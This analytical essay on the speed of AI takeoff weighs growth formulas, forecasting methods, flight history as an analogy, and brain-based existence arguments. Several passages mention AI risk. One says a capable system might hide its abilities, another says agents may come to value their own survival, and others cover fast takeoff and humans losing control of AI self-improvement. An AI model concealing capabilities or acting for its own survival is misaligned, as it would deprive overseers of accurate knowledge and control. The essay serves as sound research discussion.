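# Existence proofs and qualitative arguments about the speed of AI takeoff

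## Takeoff speed and the arguments used to forecast it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts, and serious guesses run from hours to centuries. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes this from "timelines", which it uses for the date when human-level AI arrives. A person can think human-level AI is fifty years away and still expect the takeoff to last less than a month.

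The idea that takeoff might be short goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any takeoff in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recast the question as one about reinvestment, asking how fast a mind's ability grows when it uses that ability to gain more. Good's reasoning doesn't settle this, because it fits generations of machines that each take ten years to build about as well as generations that each take an hour.

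How people can prepare for advanced AI depends heavily on whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the long dispute between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes both cases. If takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming and can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but the outcome will depend on many competing companies and states. If it is sudden, researchers must have their safety methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever owns the first system to take off will have most of the control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that people would have to make decisions on many other problems much faster than existing institutions can deliberate.

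The leading AI companies already treat takeoff speed as a practical problem. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' code. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) argues that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight while they remain unsure how to align it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that each company stop at agreed capability limits until its ability to monitor its models catches up.

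### What counts as fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual terms for takeoff speed. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarises them, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine matches a representative human adult to when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

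The start and end of a takeoff are both hard to identify in practice. AI systems are superhuman at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, so there may never be a day when AI "reaches human level". Christiano proposed avoiding this problem by measuring economic output. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

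World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growing 100%. A takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The label "slow" is misleading, since a takeoff could pass this test and be over within a few years, which puts it in Bostrom's moderate band. The disagreement is also less absolute than the labels suggest, since Christiano, the best-known gradualist, still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

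AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked whether the economy had ever failed Christiano's test, scaled to longer periods. For each doubling of world output in the historical estimates, the researchers asked whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. They found two apparent exceptions, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less, and something similar most likely happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, so this is weak evidence, but a takeoff that counts as fast on Christiano's test may have precedents.

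Yudkowsky argues that economic output is the wrong measure of AI progress. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and a capable system with reasons to hide its abilities might do so. Capability could then rise smoothly while economic statistics barely move. The choice of scale also matters. The essay on the dispute imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Growth from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but the same rate of growth later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year and completely changes society.

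### Hardware, architecture, training and capability

Arguments about takeoff easily go wrong when they conflate hardware, architecture, training and capability. *Hardware* is the chips and how much computation they can do. *Architecture* is the basic design of an AI system, including its structure and learning method but not its size or the hardware it runs on. *Training* is the process by which a system with a given architecture acquires knowledge and skills. *Capability* is what the finished system can do.

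The capability of today's language models depends on their architecture, their training and the hardware used. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Jakub Pachocki, 2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data, which for a language model mostly means predicting text. After this stage, called pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good results and, as Kaplan explains, teaches it things like solving science problems and writing code. A company can get a much more capable model from the same architecture by using more hardware, or by training it better on the same hardware. It can also change the architecture to get more capability from the chips it already has.

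*Design space* is the set of all possible architectures. Engineers have tried only a small part of it, and evolution produced at least one design that nobody has built, the human brain. Many arguments for a fast takeoff amount to the claim that this space contains a fast region, meaning architectures for which adding hardware raises capability greatly and quickly. The existence of such a region would not establish whether or when AI developers will reach it.

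### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom organised the subject around one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making the system smarter, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose, in made-up units, that a laboratory applies 100 units of effort to a system with a difficulty of 20. The system improves by 5 points a year. The rate can then change in several ways:

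| Change | Effort | Difficulty | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Effort rises tenfold | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Difficulty falls to a tenth | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Both happen | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Effort and difficulty both rise tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

Effort might jump because a promising system attracts money and researchers, and later because the system does the research itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Difficulty might fall because of a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that a new kind of AI could use at once. It might also fall if the system could read at machine speed and had not yet read the books in the world's libraries.

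A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, doubted that such windfalls would still be available when a machine reached human level. If hardware is cheap and useful, a project will have bought plenty of it by then, and a machine that reads quickly will have read most of the internet while it was still far less capable. The objection has held up well for reading, at least, since developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text long before the models could do much skilled work.

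Most of the dispute concerns the last row of the table. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) described the two main cases, assuming that the system's contribution to the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion. Benthall thinks the second case is plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

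Bostrom discusses diminishing returns and argues that a fast or moderate takeoff could happen even if difficulty rose slightly, so Benthall is also wrong to write that Bostrom never mentions rising difficulty. They disagree about how steeply it rises. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, so that effort equals intelligence *I*, and difficulty is proportional to *I* raised to some power *p*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *I* raised to the power 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0 growth is exponential, with *p* = ½ intelligence grows roughly as the square of time, and with *p* = 1 it grows linearly. With *p* below zero, improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, and in this model intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

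Bostrom works through a case of that last kind. Constant outside effort has been doubling a system's ability every 18 months, and difficulty falls as ability rises. After crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the curve goes to infinity 18 months after crossover. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offers the equations as "intended for illustration only" and expects physical limits to intervene. Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or difficulty. The formula helps sort considerations, but it doesn't supply the value of *p*.

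### Three ways to forecast takeoff

The simplest way to forecast takeoff speed is to measure progress and extend the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but models from 2024 and 2025 suggested a doubling about every three and a half months. Over two years, the slower trend multiplies task length by about 11 and the faster one by more than 100.

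Better statistics help somewhat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a curve that passes this test can still mispredict next year's capabilities if whatever caused the acceleration runs out.

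OpenAI's pretraining results are an example of this problem. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. That could be an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of human research at once. If so, the rapid fall will end once that backlog of research is used up. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but does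 not insist on it. Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence about what caused the change, in addition to the loss figures.

Some forecasters estimate the quantities that drive AI progress and calculate the speed of takeoff from them. Tom Davidson did this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using another definition of takeoff: the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as the first. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. A simulation of investment and research gave a median of three years for that increase.

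Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three feedback loops and estimates the delay in each. When AI improves AI software, training each new leading model takes about three months. When AI designs better chips, factories need many months to produce them in quantity, and when AI expands chip production, building new factories takes years. These delays alone make a takeoff in minutes look unlikely, at least if each round of improvement requires a new training run, but fine-tuning and other adjustments to a finished model are much quicker.

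For software, the most important number is the returns parameter, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI-driven progress speeds up even on fixed hardware. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the simplest version of the model, AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Each doubling then takes about 11% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and about 39% less if *r* is 3.6. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress slows. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%.

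**Qualitative arguments from what is possible.** A qualitative argument concerns causes and directions and gives no measured rates. Examples are Good's argument and Bostrom's case that effort will rise after human level while difficulty probably holds steady or drops. The advantage of such arguments over the other methods is that they can deal with architectures nobody has built, for which there is no trend to extend and no parameter to estimate. However, they are less precise. *Superintelligence 6* lays out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps, one of which is that difficulty will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, but nobody has measured that growth. The participant who doubted the windfalls called the chapter's arguments "too qualitative to infer that anything particularly unusual would happen", while allowing that the conclusion might still be true.

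Some qualitative arguments rest on an existence argument, which is meant to show that something is possible, usually by giving an example. The most common example is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and does things that engineers spent decades failing to reproduce, so better designs than theirs must have been possible. To conclude that takeoff will be fast, one must also show that such a design would improve quickly with more hardware and that somebody will find it.

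## What an existence argument proves

The example that an existence argument points to is called its witness. In the takeoff debate, such arguments aim to show that at least one fast-growing design is possible. It is easy to mistakenly conclude from this that AI will take off fast, or to argue against a fast takeoff and think one has refuted the claim that such a design is possible.

### Four claims

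People often run together four claims that need different evidence:

1. A fast-growing design exists somewhere in design space.
2. People can find such a design.
3. A particular architecture, such as the one behind today's language models, is such a design.
4. A fast takeoff will happen.

The first claim puts no limit on how hard the search is. Suppose the design is a computer program. A machine that listed every possible program, shortest first, would eventually reach it, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length. At 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. Getting from the first claim to the second requires a further premise that the search methods developers actually use lead towards fast-growing designs, and do so with the resources developers have.

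The second claim doesn't specify an architecture, so people might be able to find a fast-growing design and still spend thirty years working on others. Evidence for the third claim has to come from the architecture itself, mainly from measurements of how its capability changes as its hardware grows. Establishing the third claim would also establish the first two, since people would already have the design. So existence arguments matter most while nobody has shown that any actual architecture grows fast.

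Even an AI design capable of fast growth might never cause a fast takeoff. Somebody has to run it on enough hardware, and no bottleneck can stand in the way, such as experiments that take months however quickly an AI system plans them. People might also decide to hold the system back.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separates steps like these. His argument is about AI systems designing better AI systems rather than about added hardware, but its logic is similar. Its three premises are that there will be human-level AI, that people will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The brain is evidence for the first premise. The second depends on whether people reach human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, one that can easily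 be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because although it produces human-level intelligence, people can't produce more intelligent children by getting better at it. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible.

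Chalmers's third premise requires each generation of AI to be capable of building a significantly better one. This may not hold for every possible system, so Chalmers requires only that it hold for one type of system, provided that people can build the first system of that type. The weaker premise is much easier to believe, but it makes the argument depend more on the proviso, since a rare type is likely to be harder to find than a common one. The conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means absent disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation, or a motive to stop.

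### Specimens, constructions and proofs without an example

A working example is the most convincing support for the first claim. Nobody needs a theory of flight to accept that birds fly, so no mistake in a theory can undermine the conclusion. But we can have an example without knowing how to build another, and it proves only that what it actually does is possible. The brain is an example of human-level intelligence but not of a fast-growing design, because nobody has given a brain a thousand times more hardware and watched what happened. Arguments that start from the brain, such as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's, therefore need further premises to reach conclusions about growth.

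An explicit construction is a full description of a design. One example is the "Gödel machine", which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. An explicit construction removes the need to search for a design, but the design may be useless in practice. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that there were large practical obstacles to using one as a path to AI.

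A proof can also show that something exists without producing an example. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday because there are only 366 possible birthdays, but this proof doesn't identify the pair. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that for any continuous function and any desired accuracy, some neural network matches the function that closely over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, although people often cite it to explain why neural networks work so well.

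*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that an accurate and stable network can exist even though the standard way of training networks never produces it. The paper considers networks that sort inputs into two classes. Developers normally fix the size of a network before they train it. For many simple sorting problems, and with enough data relative to that size, some network of the chosen size will very probably label every training and test example correctly. But for every network of that size, some tiny change, affecting at most two of the numbers in an input, makes it give wrong answers on many of the examples. A network that is both accurate and stable does exist, but its size has to depend on the data, so developers would have to stop choosing the size in advance. Adding data or training the same network more cleverly would not fix the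 problem.

The second theorem shows that for some standard training problems, a near-optimal network exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute it with probability greater than one half.

Neither theorem is about growth with hardware, so neither is direct evidence about takeoff. But they show that people may be unable to find a neural network that exists, even a quite ordinary one. The first theorem also shows that one method may fail where another could succeed.

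Sometimes knowing that a solution exists is enough to give a method for finding it. If a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, a computer that tries whole numbers in turn will eventually find one. This works because whole numbers are easy to list and a solution is easy to check. AI architectures are much harder to check, since developers may have to train each candidate at large scale to see how its capabilities grow.

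### Birds and powered flight

The history of flight is a useful test case because everyone involved had seen birds, which prove that something heavier than air can fly. Serious people still disagreed about whether a person would ever do it.

In his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb accepted that a model with a bird's wings, movements and weight would fly like a bird, but he doubted that a much larger machine would. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight goes up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb saw the same limit in nature, where the range of flying animals starts with insects and "stops with the condor", a bird much lighter than a man that reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the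 handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take some new metal or some new force.

Newcomb was right that birds prove only that flight is possible at the weight of birds. His mistake was to treat the heaviest known flyer as roughly the heaviest possible one. An existing example proves that what it does is possible, but it doesn't settle whether anything beyond that is possible. Likewise, the human brain doesn't prove that much greater intelligence is possible, nor is it evidence that greater intelligence is impossible.

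Newcomb went further on another occasion. According to Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, he considered it demonstrated that "no possible combination" of known substances, machines and forces could produce a practicable machine for long-distance human flight. Existence arguments work best against this kind of claim, because a single success is enough to refute it. No number of crashed prototypes could have proved it, since the next combination might work. But the success had to match the claim. A condor didn't count, because the claim was about machines carrying people, and the Wright brothers' first short hops in 1903 didn't settle the part about long distances, which Harry Atwood's flight from St. Louis to New York did.

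The existence of birds didn't indicate when people would fly. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes an October 1903 *New York Times* editorial whose writer tried to work out the date from evolution. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flyer and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then guessed that mathematicians and mechanics would need between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial. The guess assumes that engineers are a thousand times slower than evolution, and nothing about birds supports that figure or any other.

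Wilbur Wright did little better at predicting when people would fly. In a letter of May 1900, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, he wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". Yet in 1901 he told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Aviation Quotations traces this remark to a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, in which he added that the shock had made him give up making predictions. One of the best-informed believers in the existence claim had therefore overestimated the wait by a factor of about 25. Similarly, Chalmers accepted in 2010 that the brain and its evolution make a good case for human-level AI, but he put the chance of getting it by 2100 at somewhat over one half and would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

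A better forecast of powered flight was possible, but it required more information than birds could provide. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, proposed that the main constraint on flight was how much power an engine delivers for its weight. A research assistant collected figures for historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at around the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. Birds supply one number in this forecast, a power-to-weight ratio that is enough for flight. The forecaster also has to know that this ratio is the main constraint and how fast engines are improving. Kokotajlo made his guess about engines before seeing the data, but a century after the event, when it is much easier to guess which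 variable mattered. He treats the case as weak evidence about AI and would like to see a proper survey of other inventions with a biological counterpart.

People also couldn't tell from birds how quickly aircraft would improve once they worked. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and Atwood's long-distance trip followed within eight years. Someone who knew in 1903 only that birds fly would have had no reason to expect such rapid progress rather than fifty years of short hops. This is the more important gap for takeoff, because takeoff speed is a rate of progress. Knowing that human-level intelligence is possible therefore helps very little in estimating how long the period after human-level AI will last.

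### What existence arguments do well

Many objections to advanced AI have been universal claims like Newcomb's about flight, and Chalmers discusses several. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine could match the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the brain still appears to be a physical mechanism of some kind. If it relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, then engineers could in principle build devices that use those processes too. Given this witness, a sceptic has to retreat from "no artificial system can do this" to "no system of this type can do this". The main way to keep the broader claim is to deny that the brain is a mechanism at all. Chalmers sees little evidence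 for that, though he has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical.

The narrower claims can still be true and important. If language models were incapable of some kind of reasoning, the fact that brains are capable of it would not help a developer of language models. But the sceptic now has to argue about a specific type of system, which usually requires evidence about that type.

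An existence argument also doesn't require engineers to copy the example it relies on. Kokotajlo answers the common objection that the brain is too complicated or too efficient to reproduce by arguing that evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work well enough for human purposes. Aeroplanes fly even though they use far more energy than birds and can't flap their wings, and even though people still don't fully understand how birds fly. A critic would have to show that some feature of the brain that engineers can't yet reproduce is necessary for AI, and that developers won't work it out soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo sketches an argument of this sort about learning from small amounts of data and finds it respectable but unproven.

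### From possible to probable

The main error with existence arguments is to move from "possible" to "probable" without further support. The AI developer Ben Goertzel accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of this in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review article that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He mainly criticizes their claims about the goals of AI systems. Bostrom holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants. Goertzel objects that "in principle" claims are rarely of much practical interest. His example is that classical thermodynamics allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about.

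Goertzel also objects to Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would come to value things like their own survival. He asks whether this means 10% of them or 0.01%, and says that nobody knows enough to give even a rough number. He adds that a percentage would hardly help, because the AIs people build will not be random draws from the space of possible minds. They will start as systems that people design, use and teach, and will develop from there. Goertzel had often heard people at Yudkowsky's institute argue that a "random mind" would almost surely not care about humans. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what a mind that people engineered and taught would care about.

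Goertzel does not apply these complaints to takeoff speed, but they apply there too. If some AI designs would produce a fast takeoff, they might make up a tenth of design space or a trillionth of it, and an existence argument would be equally sound in either case. Even knowing that fraction would not tell us whether takeoff will be fast, because developers do not pick architectures at random. That depends on whether the paths developers actually follow lead to such designs.

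Goertzel is not a sceptic about fast takeoff. In the same article, he agrees with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI will more likely be years than decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had put human-level AI in 2029 and the "singularity" in 2045, and Goertzel expected the gap to be significantly shorter than those 16 years. He does criticise a passage in which Bostrom describes a fast takeoff where nobody notices anything unusual before "the game is already lost". He calls it extremely slanted because it assumes a bad outcome for humans, but he doesn't dispute the speed.

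A good reply to the point about random draws is that the search is biased towards fast growth. Developers can buy hardware, so they select architectures that make good use of it. Chalmers also observes that machine learning and artificial evolution, the methods by which people would probably reach human-level AI, are both likely to be extendible, so people could push them further. And Kokotajlo argues that finding a working design gets easier as computing power grows, because more and cruder designs become good enough. Scaling up a bad design might not rescue it, just as a better engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly, but more computing power gives the search more ways to succeed.

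I find no estimate of the size of this bias in any of these works. It is weaker for speed than for capability in general, because developers can only select for growth that they can observe at scales they can afford. This favours architectures that improve steadily over ones that would improve explosively on hardware nobody has yet. Kokotajlo's point could also count against a fast takeoff. If plentiful hardware makes crude designs workable, AI might pass human level on a slow-growing design well before anybody finds a fast-growing one. The reply shows that the fast region could be a tiny part of design space and still be a likely destination, but it doesn't show that the region is a likely destination.

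### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show how much difference an existence argument can make. Suppose that a fast takeoff requires four things:

- A fast-growing design exists (probability 0.99).
- Developers find one first, before slower designs have carried AI far past human level (0.3).
- No bottleneck holds it back (0.4).
- There is enough hardware for it to grow on (0.5).

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives the chance that all four hold, about 0.06. The table shows how this result changes with the inputs.

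| Existence | Found first | No bottleneck | Enough hardware | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.722 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

Someone who is already 99% sure that the design exists would barely change their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff if they became certain, whereas doubling the chance that developers find the design first would double that estimate. Two people can agree entirely about whether the design exists and still put the chance of a fast takeoff at 6% and 72%. Further argument about what is possible would not settle their disagreement.

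The result is different for someone who started at 0.05 on existence, perhaps because they thought the human brain was close to the best possible design. With the other numbers unchanged, this person initially assigns a 0.3% chance to a fast takeoff. If an argument moves them to 0.99 on existence, their probability of a fast takeoff should rise to about 5.9%, roughly a twentyfold increase. They would still think a fast takeoff unlikely, but a 6% risk may justify preparations that a 0.3% risk does not.

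The calculation covers only one route to a fast takeoff. Systems whose architectures respond to hardware in an ordinary way might also produce one if enough of them work on research at once. So even if these numbers are right, 6% is not an estimate of the total chance of a fast takeoff.

The reason for believing in existence can also affect the later probabilities. If the witness was produced by a blind process like evolution, that is some evidence that a deliberate search would succeed, and the sceptic might also raise "found first" from 0.3 to 0.45. The result would then be about 8.9%, a thirtyfold increase. A sceptic whose only evidence was an impractical construction like the Gödel machine should lower "found first" instead, because the chance of developers finding a version they could run might be far below 0.3. That sceptic could raise existence to 0.99 and barely change their estimate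 for takeoff.

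## The human brain as proof that a better design exists

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the fullest recent brain-based argument for a fast takeoff. Byrnes, who works on how brains learn, expects a small group to develop a new kind of AI that goes from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a week. ("Foom" is slang for such a takeoff.) He guesses that this kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, so his claim is about the speed of takeoff rather than an early date. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and think today's language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

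### From the cortex to an undiscovered method

The argument begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of characteristic cell types and connections. People use it for vision, language, movement and reasoning, and Byrnes thinks this one algorithm is basically what makes humans intelligent.

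A similar argument applies to the whole brain, even for someone who doubts this about the cortex. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. An adult brain has at least a hundred trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify each one, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any change to this design.

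Byrnes argues that language models lack something the brain has. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people can do this, but in 2025 no AI could. Byrnes expects that language models never will, whatever developers add to them. He concludes that some other learning method can do it, that nobody has discovered it yet, and that its core is fairly simple. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories conflict, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If one of the theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a system that does what people do.

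The brain is strong evidence that a general learning method exists and can work with little data. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion.

The human brain is weaker evidence that the method is simple. One commenter on the essay estimates that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about a megabyte, but adds that people might still need a long time to work out what it does. A megabyte is eight million bits, far too many to search blindly, so a design can be short and still be very hard to find. Another commenter points out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, each difficult to discover.

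The human brain gives no support to the claim that language models will never reach that point. Byrnes says he doesn't argue for this claim in the essay.

### From the method to a fast takeoff

Nothing so far implies any particular speed. Byrnes gets to a fast takeoff by adding several estimates.

OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like system could go from random settings to human level with less than a thousandth of that. He guesses that one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough, though training might take many months. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. This roughly fits his estimate, since ten of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed perform 2 × 10²² operations in a little over three weeks. But Byrnes declines to defend the estimate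 in this essay, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. A commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's upper limit, which would cost around $200,000 today. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so an error of this size would matter little.

Byrnes also estimates how much research would remain before superintelligence once the new AI did something impressive that language models can't. He puts it at 0 to 30 person-years, and a team of 15 could finish 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, has millions of person-years of research covering the same gap. His main reason is the simple core. He adds that a brain-like system would have to reach human understanding without copying human text, much as the program AlphaZero learned to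 play without copying human games. He argues that any flaw that would keep the system from superintelligence would therefore also have kept it from being impressive. Once it reached human level, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

The calendar time of zero to two years follows from these two estimates. At the low end, a single training run passes both thresholds within about a week.

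This takeoff does not need AI systems that improve AI systems. In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes thinks the difficulty of improvement will be low once somebody has the right method, so progress will be fast even if the effort stays the same. Self-improvement might shorten the takeoff further.

| Step | What the brain shows | What rests on Byrnes's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general learning method exists | People have one | Nothing further |
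| Its core is fairly simple | The design fits in a small genome | The cortex does most of the work, by one principle |
| Language models lack it | Nothing | They will never run large projects alone |
| One gaming GPU can train it | A brain learns in one lifetime on 20 watts | How many chip operations match the brain's work |
| It can go far beyond human level | Some people are much abler than others | More neurons, speed and copying would add up |
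| 0–30 person-years of research remain | Nothing | Little is missing once the system is impressive |
| Takeoff lasts 0–2 years | Nothing | Training is quick and developers don't hold back |

The brain provides the least evidence about the lower half of the table, which contains nearly everything that makes the takeoff fast. A person could accept Byrnes's whole account of the cortex and still think the remaining research would take 3,000 person-years.

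### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that somebody would surely have found a much more powerful method by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano and accepts part of it, agreeing that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which was simple in hindsight but came after decades of confusion.

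Most of these examples are poor matches for AI. Few people were looking for a better suitcase, and nobody spent billions of dollars on it. The chain reaction is a closer match because the prize was enormous, but physicists achieved it in 1942, only four years after the discovery of fission. Byrnes answers that AI developers may likewise be waiting for a missing piece of understanding. That is possible, but the chain reaction would then be an example of rapid progress after a scientific discovery, not of an opportunity that everyone overlooked.

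His better reply is that the cortex works and nobody can explain how, so at least one important learning method must still be undiscovered. This reply fails if AI researchers have already found the method without recognising it. One commenter argues that they have, citing researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several newer architectures match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but don't substantially beat it. This suggests that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale.

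The newer architectures are weak evidence about the brain because developers train all of them in much the same way on much the same text, so they could share a limit that the cortex doesn't have. The difference in data is stronger evidence. A transformer needs tens of thousands of times as many words as a person does, which would be hard to explain if it already used the cortex's method.

### What evolution may have contributed

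One possible answer is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution worked on the brain for hundreds of millions of years, and a comparison that counts only one lifetime of learning omits this. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter asked why the computing needed for human-level AI should be closer to one lifetime's worth than to evolution's. The reply was that evolution seems extremely wasteful, but that both possibilities deserve some weight.

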